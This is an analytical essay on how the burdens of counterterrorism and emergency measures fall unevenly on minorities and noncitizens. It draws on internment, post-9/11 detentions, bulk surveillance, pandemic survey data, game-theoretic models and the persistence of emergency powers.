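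Someone who treats the right to a trial as a strict side constraint doesn't need to ask whose liberty is lost. She would reject detention without trial even if the government chose the detainees by lottery from the whole population. But she would also have to release a man she believed was planning to bomb a train, if the evidence against him was too weak or too secret to use in court. If she makes an exception for him because the passengers have rights too, she has to decide how much suspicion is enough, and whether to require the same amount for foreigners as for citizens.

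## Who has borne the cost of security measures

The British government used its 2001 power of indefinite detention on fewer than twenty men, all of them foreign nationals, while everyone else kept the right to a trial. Macdonald writes that anti-terrorism laws generally reduce the liberty of only a small proportion of the population, who are likely to come from ethnic minorities and whom other people already regard as probable offenders. The distributive critique relies on such claims. If most security measures burdened everyone about equally, the rows of the distributive matrix would be similar, and talk of a single balance would do little harm.

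### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. The order named no ethnic group, but the army used it to remove about 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government confined them without charges in inland camps. About two-thirds were American citizens, and most of the others were immigrants whom the law barred from citizenship. The often-cited figure of 120,000 also counts people who entered the camps later, including babies born there.

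In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Japanese American man who had refused to leave his home area when the military ordered Japanese Americans removed from the West Coast. Nearly forty years later, a federal commission found that military necessity had not justified the removal, and it blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Congress apologised in 1988 and gave each survivor $20,000.

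The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy. It interned thousands of Germans and some Italians, but officials mostly chose them individually, and the army never removed German Americans or Italian Americans from the coast en masse.

Hawaii is an even better comparison, because the Japanese had attacked it and people of Japanese ancestry were more than a third of its population. Yet the authorities interned only 1 or 2 percent of them. Instead, they put the whole territory under martial law until 1944, with curfews and military courts for everyone. Removing a third of the islands' people would have severely damaged the economy, and the army was short of ships to carry them. So where the government couldn't confine the burden to a small group, it chose a measure that burdened everyone. This fits Cole's claim that majorities prefer to impose sacrifices on other people, although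 Hawaii also had less organised hostility towards its Japanese residents than California did.

Internment is the clearest American case of an uneven burden. Critics of security measures often cite it because it was extreme, but an extreme case is not evidence of how common such burdens are.

### Detention and registration after September 2001

Cole says that the government detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in the campaign that followed the September 11 attacks, and called more than 80,000 to Special Registration, a programme that required certain visitors to report to immigration offices. Writing several years later, he says that none of them stood convicted of a terrorist crime.

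Cole's count of detentions is much higher than the inspector general's because it includes more kinds of detention. In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the cases of 762 foreigners held on immigration charges during the investigation of the attacks. Cole started with the roughly 1,200 people whom the department said it had detained in the first two months, after which it stopped publishing a running total. He added about 1,100 people arrested in a drive against foreigners who had ignored deportation orders, and about 2,700 detained when they came to register.

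His total is therefore compatible with the inspector general's, but it includes people whom the government might have deported anyway. It also overlaps with the registration figure, so adding 5,000 to 80,000 would count some people twice.

Most of these detentions were based on ordinary immigration law, which nearly all of the 762 had broken, for instance by overstaying a visa. But millions of people in the United States had broken immigration law at the time, and most of them were from Latin America, whereas the largest group among the 762 was Pakistani. The inspector general found that the FBI took an average of 80 days to clear a detainee, and that officials generally opposed releasing anyone on bond before then. At a federal detention centre in Brooklyn, some guards physically and verbally abused the detainees.

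Special Registration applied to men and boys aged 16 or over from 25 countries, nearly all mainly Muslim, who were in the United States on temporary visas. Official data support Cole's figure for this program. The Department of Homeland Security reported in 2003 that 83,519 people had registered inside the country, and that it had begun deportation proceedings against 13,799 of them and detained 2,870.

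The burden differed among the 80,000 registrants. About one in six faced deportation and about one in thirty spent time in custody, while most of the others waited, answered questions and gave their fingerprints.

Nobody disputes that these measures fell almost entirely on noncitizens from a few parts of the world. That alone doesn't show the measures were unjustified, since even a fair government looking for the hijackers' associates would have questioned more Arab noncitizens than anyone else.

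### Stops without suspicion in Britain

The wording of Section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 did not single out any group. Once a senior officer had designated an area and the Home Secretary had confirmed it, police there could stop and search anyone for articles connected with terrorism, without needing to suspect them of anything. The police kept renewing the designation for all of Greater London. Government statistics show searches rose from about 33,000 in 2004–05 to about 117,000 in 2007–08.

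In that last year, nearly two-thirds of the people searched were white, and between a sixth and a fifth were Asian, which in British statistics mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi origin. How unequal this was depends on the population used for comparison. Asians were under 5 percent of the population of England and Wales in the 2001 census, so their share of searches was about four times their share of the population. But most searches took place in London, where Asians were about 12 percent of the population, which lowers the ratio to about one and a half. Even the London figure is only a rough guide to whom the police singled out, because the people who walk past a railway station or government building may differ from the city's residents.

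In January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that section 44 violated the right to private life because it gave officers too much discretion. Two people, one of them a journalist, had brought the case after police searched them near a protest at an arms fair. Officers needed no grounds for a search, so the person searched could hardly prove that an officer had misused the power. The judges saw a clear risk of discrimination and noted statistics showing that the power disproportionately affected black and Asian people.

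They also cited the government's independent reviewer, who had found that police were searching some white people purely to make the figures look more balanced. In the hypothetical case of the even and uneven policies, spreading the police's mistakes across the whole population at least made everyone safer. These extra searches took liberty from white people without making anyone safer, so more equal figures are not always evidence of a fairer policy.

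### Do emergencies make minorities worse off?

Critics of emergency measures often cite a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court suggested that judges should examine laws aimed at minorities more closely, because prejudice may prevent the political process from protecting them. Lawyers call this a democratic failure. Posner and Vermeule could accept every figure so far, but in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2006) they argue that such failures are no more likely in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct them in emergencies. They also doubt the related argument that courts should give foreigners special protection in emergencies. According to Legal History Blog (2008), their reason is that an emergency doesn't change the structure of voting and representation.

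A list of wrongs committed in wartime can't show that war makes wrongs more likely unless someone compares it with a similar list for peacetime. Minorities also lose in peacetime. Before the Second World War, California and other western states stopped Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, and in 1924 Congress barred nearly all further immigration from Japan. Emergencies can also help some minorities. In 1941 Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industries, and in 1943 Congress repealed the laws excluding Chinese immigrants, partly because China was an ally.

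But the distributive critique doesn't depend on emergencies being worse for minorities than normal times. If a minority bears most of the burden in both, a single balance between liberty and security is misleading in both. Posner and Vermeule argue against a different claim, that judges should be more suspicious of the government during an emergency than at other times.

Even that claim can hold if the rate of failure stays the same. Suppose prejudice distorts one decision in ten in any year. In peacetime a distorted decision might deny a group the right to buy land, and in an emergency it might put the group in camps. The same rate of failure does far more harm in an emergency, which would give judges a reason to be more careful, as long as their intervention did more good than harm.

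McDonald's 2007 student note, *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, also disputes the claim about rates, using internment as a case study. A West Coast coalition had wanted to exclude people of Japanese descent for years, but its demands had no mainstream appeal before the war. The war gave it the political support it lacked, and its members knew this. McDonald accepts that peacetime prejudice and real security concerns both played a part, but thinks the coalition's use of the emergency was the main cause.

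*Requiem for Korematsu* (2019) describes how this support grew. In January 1942 a *Los Angeles Times* editorial demanded the "immediate removal" of Japanese people from the most dangerous areas, and the city's Chamber of Commerce wanted to evacuate everyone of Japanese ethnicity, including citizens. The nationally syndicated columnist Walter Lippmann also backed removal. Local business interests explain the Chamber's position much better than Lippmann's, so his column is some evidence that the war had changed opinion outside the old coalition.

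This is a good counterexample to the view that nothing relevant changes in an emergency, but it is only one case, and McDonald is ambivalent about applying the theory of democratic failure more broadly.

Voters' priorities can also change while the rules of an election stay the same. In a crisis, frightened voters are likely to reward politicians much more for security than for liberty. Posner and Vermeule had asked why a government would ever restrict liberty unnecessarily, and Macdonald responds with a British example. After the House of Lords ruled against the detention of foreigners, the Prime Minister and the Home Secretary both insisted that their first responsibility was the nation's security. Macdonald thinks they were protecting themselves against blame.

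Fear of blame can make the burden uneven even if ministers have no prejudice. A minister who releases a suspect may lose office if he then plants a bomb. She is unlikely to lose many votes if she keeps an innocent foreigner in prison, and the prisoner himself can't vote against her.

Cole accepts that foreign nationals have no vote in normal times either, so he thinks the unchanged structure of voting is little comfort to them. An emergency changes how much the majority wants to take from them. Cole therefore thinks constitutional law has to resist the pressures that dominate ordinary politics, and points out that countries nearly always come to regret the repression they carried out during a crisis.

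Regret is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge a measure differently once the danger has passed and tend to forget measures that nobody came to regret. *Korematsu* also supports Posner and Vermeule, since the Supreme Court could have protected a minority during an emergency and didn't. The House of Lords' 2004 ruling against the government, by eight judges to one, supports Cole's confidence in judges. Overall, the evidence seems to support Cole's account of what majorities do, at least where the people affected can't vote, but it is more mixed on whether judges will protect them.

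Posner and Vermeule assume that governments' mistakes in a crisis are random, and Ní Aoláin notes that their book relies on six periods of American history. Even if they are right, a government might randomly restrict liberty too much in one year and too little in the next, but still impose every excessive restriction on the same group.

### Measures that burden everyone

Airport screening is the best example of a security measure whose burden is widely shared, since nearly every passenger goes through it and gets some protection in return. But only some passengers face extra questioning or are on a watch list. After a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, the United States ordered extra screening for everyone flying in from fourteen countries, most with Muslim majorities. It replaced that rule a few months later with one based on intelligence about particular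 threats.

Bulk data collection can affect people equally when the data is gathered but very unequally when it is searched. After 2001 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the American government, collected records of who had called whom for a large share of the country's telephone calls. Its analysts started searches from a small set of numbers, fewer than 300 in 2012, then looked at whom the users of those numbers had called and whom those contacts had called. Most Americans' records were in the database, but only people a few calls away from a suspect were likely to attract an analyst's attention.

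A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agency collects the phone records of everyone in a country of 1,000,000 people, 50,000 of whom belong to a minority, and its agents question anyone who often calls a certain region abroad. One in every 1,000 members of the majority does so, or 950 people. Many members of the minority have relatives in the region, and one in 50 of them calls it often, or 1,000 people. The minority makes up 5 percent of the people whose records are collected but just over half of those questioned, and each member is twenty times as likely to be questioned as a member of the majority.

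A defender of bulk collection can fairly say that the visit is the serious burden and that very few people in either group receive one. But if collection alone takes away liberty, as Pettit might think if nobody can check how officials use the records, then collection also burdens many people. Whether the measure is a counterexample therefore depends partly on which loss one counts. A full matrix would need separate columns for having one's records in the database and for what officials do with them.

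### Who is willing to give up liberty

Supporters of security measures sometimes reply that the public accepts them. The best survey evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments restricted almost everyone's movements at once. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) ran two online surveys for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, with about 550,000 responses in total from 15 countries. One covered about a thousand people a week in each of 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. In the other, they asked 13,352 people in seven countries more detailed questions in the spring of 2020.

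For the main question, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were willing to sacrifice their "own rights and freedoms" in such a crisis for the health and well-being of the whole society. The researchers counted anything above 5 as willing. At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 percent were willing, ranging from 42 percent in Japan to 83 percent in China.

In every country studied, people with less income or education were less willing to give up civil liberties than more advantaged people. Black Americans were also less willing than white Americans, although COVID-19 hit Black communities harder. Alsan and colleagues suggest that this reflects a long struggle for equal rights, and that people who can't lobby or donate depend more on ordinary democratic freedoms. In an earlier working-paper version, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) also report that people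 who had lived under communist governments were less willing. These results fit the distributive critique, because people with more reason to expect the state to use its powers against them seem less ready to grant it those powers.

In the study's simple model of these choices, person *i* gives up liberty *j* when the risk she perceives, *R*ᵢ, is greater than her threshold for that liberty, *c*ᵢⱼ. A group can therefore be less willing to give up a liberty because it sees less danger or because it values the liberty more. The study doesn't try to separate these explanations. The heavy toll of COVID-19 on Black Americans suggests that their thresholds were higher, but the toll reflects actual risk, and the model depends on perceived risk.

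Worry about health made people more willing to give up civil liberties. Worried people may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used weekly changes in local deaths from COVID-19 to estimate the effect of worry itself. An increase of one standard deviation in worry is roughly the gap between an average respondent and one more worried than five in six of the others. Such an increase raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points, to accept government control of the media by 17.4 points, and to relax privacy protections by 12.9 points.

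The researchers also ran an experiment in which a random half of the respondents outside China read about how fast the disease spreads and how it can overwhelm hospitals. An increase in worry of the same size, when caused by this information, raised willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 points. Without the information, respondents on average would support tracking everyone's phones only if it saved at least 55 of every 100 people who would otherwise die. The extra worry lowered this number by about 14.

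But the information also explained how public health measures could relieve the hospitals, so some people may have become more willing because they now thought restrictions would work, rather than because they were more afraid. The estimate from local deaths avoids this problem and is smaller, so it is probably safer to use.

Information can also make people more protective of their rights. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports another experiment, with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Some respondents were told how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. They became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run. A majority in one survey is therefore weak evidence of lasting consent, since people's answers depend partly on which danger they have just read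 about.

Survey answers may also differ from behaviour. Alsan and colleagues checked this with a separate sample and found that answers correlated with choices about donating to civil liberties groups and supporting petitions against lockdowns. *Trading Privacy for the Greater Social Good* (2020) studied behaviour directly, using phone users in 20 American cities who could opt out of sharing their location. More people generally opted out in neighbourhoods where residents kept less distance. Because this compares neighbourhoods, it can't show whether the people who opted out were the ones who ignored distancing, or why they opted out.

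Studies of who favours restrictions often leave out who would bear them. *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies* cites earlier research linking political conservatism to a willingness to restrict civil liberties, but a person can support a restriction because she expects it to fall on others. In *Trading-off health safety, civil liberties, and unemployment based on communication strategies* (2025), participants considered whether to vote for lifting pandemic measures. On average, they rated the threat from lifting the measures at 5.44 out of 7, and the loss of liberty from keeping them even higher. The liberty score combines statements about restrictions on oneself and on others, so two people could have the same score even if one expected to lose a great deal personally and the other almost nothing.

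Alsan and colleagues asked respondents separately about limits on their own rights and about whether they would impose strict limits on the rights of "other people" for the sake of the whole society. But they did not specify who those other people were. During a lockdown, most respondents probably pictured the whole population, themselves included. Someone who agreed to such limits might answer quite differently if asked whether the police should detain several thousand foreigners to make everyone else safer, and the foreigners would presumably disagree with those who said yes.

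## What governments did with the powers they were given

People who tell a survey they would give up liberty in a crisis presumably expect the measures to work. They probably also expect the government to use its new powers only against the danger it described, and to give them up afterwards. Supporters and critics of balancing make different assumptions about how often these expectations are met. For some American and British powers, enough figures have now been published to check those assumptions.

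### Bulk telephone records

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Officials defended the agency's surveillance by saying it had helped disrupt more than fifty terrorist plots around the world.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government body whose five members could read classified files, checked this claim for the telephone records in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). Its main finding, reprinted by the research site beSpacific in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*, was that in no case involving a threat to the United States had the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The Board also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped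 to uncover an unknown plot. The closest to a success was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

The Board advised the government to end the programme. Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote separate statements, which the librarians' website Free Government Information lists as dissents. They thought counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because agents can also use such records to establish that a foreign plotter has no accomplices in America and then spend their time elsewhere. This is a fair point, but the telephone companies kept records for their own purposes, and the government could ask them for the records of a particular suspect's calls. The dissenters therefore needed to show that bulk collection added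 something to those requests, and the Board had looked for such a benefit and found very little.

Six months later the Board reached a more favourable conclusion about a different programme, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The Board found about thirty cases in which this surveillance had provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot. Together, the two reports are much stronger evidence than either alone that an outside body with access to secret files can tell a useful programme from a nearly useless one. Posner and Vermeule doubt that judges can do this, although judges seldom have a year and a staff of investigators to examine a programme.

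Searching a large database for unknown terrorists tends to flag far more innocent people than terrorists, because terrorists are so rare. In a 2008 report, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, doubted that automated tools could detect and prevent attacks, and warned that even well-run programmes would probably flag many innocent people. Suppose 10 people in a country of 1,000,000 are plotting an attack, and a program correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 10 plotters and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a plotter. Starting from a known suspect's telephone number, as the NSA did, avoids much of this problem, but it works only when the police already have a suspect.

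### Convictions after the detentions

Cole claims that none of the roughly 5,000 detainees stood convicted of a terrorist crime. The exact wording matters, because a Detroit jury did convict two men in 2003 of conspiring to support terrorists, and the FBI had arrested one of them six days after the attacks. A judge threw out the terrorism convictions the next year at the government's request, because the prosecution had withheld evidence from the defence.

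The government's totals were far higher, but they covered other people and many other crimes. President Bush said in 2005 that terrorism investigations had led to charges against more than 400 suspects and the conviction of more than half. The Washington Post reviewed the Justice Department's list and counted 39 convictions for crimes related to terrorism or national security. Many of the others had broken immigration law or lied to investigators.

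With no convictions among 5,000 people, the detentions do not look well aimed, although convictions are an imperfect measure of preventive detention. Its purpose is to stop a crime before anyone commits it, and the evidence against a real plotter may be too weak or too secret for a trial. Suppose prosecutors could convict only one in ten of the terrorists they held. If the detainees had included 30 terrorists, the chance of no convictions would have been about 4 percent (0.9^30). So probably either fewer than 30 of the detainees were terrorists, or prosecutors did even worse than one in ten, perhaps because the government deported suspects instead of trying them.

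A few detentions could still have mattered a great deal, since nineteen hijackers were enough to carry out the September 11 attacks, but nobody has shown that any of these did. After several years, the official who ordered them should be able to identify at least one that did, even if only in private to a body like the Oversight Board.

### How less privacy could mean less security

A measure might also make people less safe even if no one makes a mistake. *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (Dragu, 2011) shows how this could happen using game theory, which studies situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

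The model has two players, a terrorist organisation and an antiterrorist agency. The law sets the level of privacy, which neither player controls. The terrorists choose how much activity to put into an attack, and the agency chooses how much effort to put into stopping it. Together, these choices determine the probability that the attack succeeds. In equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other does.

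Under the model's assumptions, as summarized in 2011 on the blog Monotonous Menagerie, more privacy makes terrorist activity easier and the agency's work harder, both in total and for each additional unit. A law that reduces privacy therefore discourages the terrorists and helps the agency, and both of these direct effects make an attack less likely.

But the agency also reacts to the terrorists. If they become less active, extra effort prevents fewer attacks, so the agency has less reason to make that effort. If it cuts back enough, the remaining attempts will succeed so much more often that the total risk goes up.

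Here is an invented numerical version, simpler than Dragu's general model. Let *a* be the terrorists' activity and *e* the agency's effort, each between 0 and 1, and let the probability of a successful attack be *a*(1 − *e*). The terrorists choose *a* to maximize *a*(1 − *e*) − *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how burdensome their activity is to them. The agency chooses *e* to minimize *a*(1 − *e*) + *ke*²/2, where *k* measures how burdensome its effort is. The terrorists' best choice is *a* = (1 − *e*)/*c*, and the agency's is *e* = *a*/*k*. Solving these equations gives *a* = *k*/(1 + *ck*) and *e* = 1/(1 + *ck*).

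Now suppose a new law weakens privacy. It more than doubles *c*, and it reduces *k* by a tenth:

| | Strong privacy | Weak privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Expense of terrorist activity, *c* | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Expense of agency effort, *k* | 1 | 0.9 |
| Terrorist activity, *a* | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Agency effort, *e* | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Probability of a successful attack | 16% | 20% |
| What the agency spends on effort, *ke*²/2 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
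| Agency's total loss (attack risk plus effort) | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The terrorists reduce their activity by a quarter, but the agency reduces its effort by a sixth, and an attack becomes more likely. The agency is still better off, because it gains more from the reduced effort than it loses from the higher risk.

This is an instance of Dragu's other main result, that the agency in his model always prefers less privacy, even when the reduction makes an attack more likely. The result is a problem for Posner's deference thesis, which holds that judges should defer to security officials because the officials know more than they do. Even if Dragu's agency knew everything and had no wish to persecute anyone, its advice on privacy would still be biased. This bias doesn't depend on panic, so the replies to the panic theory don't answer this objection.

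The model shows that weaker privacy can reduce security, not that it usually does. With the same equations, if terrorist activity is already expensive and *c* rises from 2 to 3 while *k* again falls from 1 to 0.9, the probability of an attack drops from 22 to 18 percent. The loss of security also depends on the agency cutting its effort when the terrorists do less. American security agencies didn't cut their effort after 2001, when Congress greatly increased their budgets. This doesn't test the model, though, because the perceived threat rose while legal protections for privacy fell.

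If the money the agency saves by reducing its effort goes back to the public, the public could spend it on hospitals, and people might be safer overall even though terrorists would be more likely to succeed. Dragu's result is about security from terrorism, which is narrower than Waldron's pure safety conception.

### Elections and the help of communities

Posner relies on elections to keep presidents from misusing counterterrorism powers. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn 2014) examines this argument with a second model. Its players are an elected executive, a typical voter, and community members who could help prevent attacks, for instance by reporting suspicious behaviour or speaking out against violence.

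The executive chooses how much repression to use, and the community chooses how much to help. Repression and community help can each prevent attacks, but the more repression the executive uses, the less the community cares about helping. The voter sees only whether an attack has happened and then decides whether to re-elect the executive.

The executive's tactics are secret, so he and the community choose at the same time. This makes restraint difficult, because the community wouldn't see it and so wouldn't give him extra help in return. If voters become more eager to punish him for an attack, he will use more repression. The community expects this and helps less, and the lost help may outweigh what the repression achieves.

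A known legal limit changes what the community can expect. Dragu and Polborn find that stronger electoral pressure increases security when such a limit is in place but can reduce security when it is not. Locking up fewer people may therefore help a government catch more terrorists, as Cole and Lobel argued when they warned about distrust among immigrants. Dragu and Polborn add a reason why a government seeking re-election might go too far anyway.

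The important assumption is that repression makes people less willing to help. Dragu and Polborn cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain, which found that people's willingness to help depended mainly on whether they saw the government's efforts as legitimate. They also list studies from Israel, Britain, Spain, France, Italy and India in which repressive tactics harmed security. In one of these, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) estimated how six British measures in Northern Ireland, including internment without trial, affected the risk of further attacks. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in that risk, and overall they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence.

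Dragu and Polborn collected these studies to show that repression can backfire, so we can't tell from the list how often it does. The 1972 operation shows that force sometimes works. In their summary for the journal's website, *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism: Less Executive Power, More Security* (2015), Dragu and Polborn make a suitably modest policy recommendation. Like Ignatieff, they say that officials who want discretionary powers should have to show that these powers achieve the intended security.

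### Measures that mainly reassure people

After an attack, people want their government to do something, and it can satisfy them with a measure that does nothing to prevent another attack. Waldron thinks such symbolic action can't justify a loss of liberty, because a person's right to a hearing matters too much to be traded for other people's satisfaction at seeing the authorities act.

This seems obviously right, but it's hard to reconcile with his view that freedom from fear is part of security. If jailing a few hundred harmless foreigners made millions of people less afraid, it would make them more secure in that sense, and he would have to explain why their relief doesn't count.

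The best answer is that people feel relieved because they wrongly think the prisoners are dangerous, and the relief would end if they learned the truth. They also haven't gained any assurance, since they can't rely on being safer. And a government can try to calm people without imprisoning anyone. Fear matters, but a government should not relieve it at a prisoner's expense.

New criminal laws are often partly symbolic. Kent Roach, a Canadian law professor whose work Ní Aoláin describes, studied his country's response to September 11. He points out that if the hijackers had planned their crimes in Canada and the police had known, prosecutors could have charged them under existing law with conspiracy to hijack and to murder before they boarded the planes. The failure was in enforcement, much like the FBI's failure to search Moussaoui's computer. Roach thinks legislatures respond to well-publicised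 atrocities by naming new crimes after them, which serves partly as a memorial and does little to correct what went wrong.

### Powers used for other purposes

Before 2001, some American courts let police search a home and tell the owner later. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act put this practice into federal law. A judge must still approve each delayed-notice warrant, but the owner may not learn of the search for weeks. Officials defended the provision as a way to avoid tipping off terrorists.

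The Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which has to report these warrants to Congress, counts them by type of crime. Its totals include requests to extend the delay:

| Year to 30 September | All requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 | 31 |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 |

In 2013, fewer than one request in 200 concerned terrorism, and more than four in five concerned drugs. The total number of requests nearly tripled in three years, while the number concerning terrorism rose by fourteen.

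This was legal, because Congress had not limited section 213 to terrorism. The section's defenders can also say that secret searches are useful against drug dealers and that a judge looked at every request. But Congress granted the power because of the threat of terrorism, and police needed it mostly for other purposes. Someone who supported the PATRIOT Act because she feared another September 11 had not agreed to make drug searches easier.

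When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, the British government froze its assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the same law that had allowed it to detain foreigners without trial. Nobody thought the bank supported terrorists, but Parliament had worded the freezing power to cover threats to the British economy as well, so the freeze was lawful.

Under section 702, by contrast, officials broke rules meant to limit the power to its purpose. The government may target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. The FBI can then search the messages it holds for a particular American's name or telephone number. It is supposed to do so only when the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

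In 2023 the government released an opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises this surveillance. It showed that the FBI had improperly searched its foreign intelligence data more than 278,000 times over several years. Agents had searched for crime victims, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 133 people arrested during the protests after police killed George Floyd. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because he thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but only eight of the names had strong enough ties to foreign activity to justify a search.

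Waldron would not be surprised that agents searched for protesters and political donors, but it's less clear that they were trying to suppress anyone. The targets came from both sides of American politics, many agents seem to have misunderstood the rule, and the published opinion doesn't show that the FBI used what it found to harm the donors or the protesters. The FBI's computers had also been searching section 702 data unless an agent chose to leave it out. The figure of 278,000 is therefore good evidence that officials ignored a limit on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they became the kind of government Shklar feared.

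The FBI's later changes support Madison's advice to guard a useful power. In 2021 it made agents opt in to searching this data, and it later required more agents to get approval first. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after. Nearly 2 million of the earlier searches came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, but even without those, the number fell by almost 90 percent in one year. The government still kept the programme, which the Oversight Board had found useful.

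In April 2024 Congress renewed section 702, wrote some of these changes into law, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of an ordinary crime. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Several months later, a federal judge in New York ruled that some warrantless searches in a terrorism case had violated the Constitution.

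The renewal lasted only until 20 April 2026. But the statute allows surveillance to continue under any court certification already in force, and a certification can last a year. The government could therefore lawfully continue surveillance well after the expiry date, even if Congress did nothing.

### The ratchet

People who call emergency powers a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction, may mean either of two things. The modest claim is that particular powers tend to outlast the emergency that produced them. The more ambitious claim, which Ní Aoláin describes, is that there is a long-term trend towards more security and less liberty.

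Posner and Vermeule think constitutional government recovers when an emergency ends, and they question what would make government powers grow but never shrink. Voters who accept a restriction because they are in danger have good reason to want it removed when the danger passes, so a politician who promises to remove it should win votes.

The history of the United States supports them on the ambitious claim. In 1918 a court sentenced Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times, to ten years in prison for a speech against the war. By 2001 the Supreme Court would not have allowed such a sentence, although the country had since been through another world war, two large wars in Asia and the Cold War. If every emergency had left Americans less free than before, they would have had very little freedom of speech left by then.

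The more modest claim, that emergency powers persist, has much better support. Ní Aoláin says that serious research consistently finds this, and also finds that states learn from these powers. Her example is Britain's Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which the government exported to its colonies and which influenced how later British cabinets governed. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 as a temporary measure, renewed or re-enacted it for 25 years, and then replaced it with a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000.

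Milstein (2020), in *Security and democratic equality*, notes that important parts of the PATRIOT Act and of the French state of emergency of 2015 to 2017 were still in effect when he wrote. Before formally ending the emergency, France moved several of its powers into ordinary law, including a version of the power to search homes. Its parliament made them permanent in 2021. Counting only declared emergencies would therefore wrongly suggest that the government had given these powers up.

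Expiry dates don't always prevent this. Congress set sixteen sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two kept expiry dates, which did eventually matter. One was section 215, the legal basis for collecting telephone records in bulk. In 2015 Congress ended bulk collection and made the NSA request records from the telephone companies instead. The new program cost about $100 million over four years and led to only one significant investigation, and the NSA closed it in 2019. Congress let both sections lapse in March 2020.

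Other powers have ended too. The Sedition Act of 1798, which outlawed malicious attacks on the government, expired in 1801, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it. Britain replaced indefinite detention of foreigners with control orders in 2005, and replaced those with a milder system in 2011. After the European Court's ruling on section 44, Parliament replaced that power with a narrower one, which police did not use until 2017.

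Pandemic restrictions are probably the largest example. Nearly all the governments that confined whole populations to their homes in 2020 had stopped within about two years. Posner and Vermeule's argument works well here, because almost every voter was under the restriction and wanted it lifted. It works less well when only a few people bear the burden. Voters who don't notice a power have no reason to demand its repeal, while the officials who use it know exactly what they would lose. The distributive critique may therefore help explain which powers last. These cases are too few and too different to prove this, and the Sedition Act, which mostly threatened opposition newspapers, still expired on schedule.

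A government can stop using a power and still keep it. The American government removed every country from the Special Registration list in 2011, so nobody had to register, but it left the rules in place until December 2016, when it repealed them a month before Donald Trump took office. On Hobbes's account, visitors from the listed countries regained their liberty in 2011, but on Pettit's they did not, because officials could still put their country back on the list.

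### States of emergency and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency.

*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article for Good Authority, explains the method of an earlier version. The measure of democracy comes from the Varieties of Democracy project, in which more than 3,000 experts assess individual countries. The data contained 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. The analysis combined these with records of declared emergencies and compared years with and without an emergency, controlling for other influences such as economic development and inequality. In that version the increase was 59 percent. When a substantial decline coincided with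 an emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

The increase is relative, so its importance depends on the original risk. Suppose a democracy has a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a normal year. A 75 percent increase would raise this to 3.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance would be about 18 percent without an emergency and about 30 percent under one. Most democracies would avoid decline in either case, but a government that declares an emergency lightly would take a serious risk. The estimate changed from 59 to 75 percent between two versions of the same study, which suggests that the exact figure is unreliable.

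The harder problem is telling cause from effect. An emergency might weaken a democracy, but a leader who already wants to weaken it might declare an emergency as a convenient way to do so, or a violent crisis might lead to both the emergency and the decline. In the first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney write that emergencies may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that makes it sicker.

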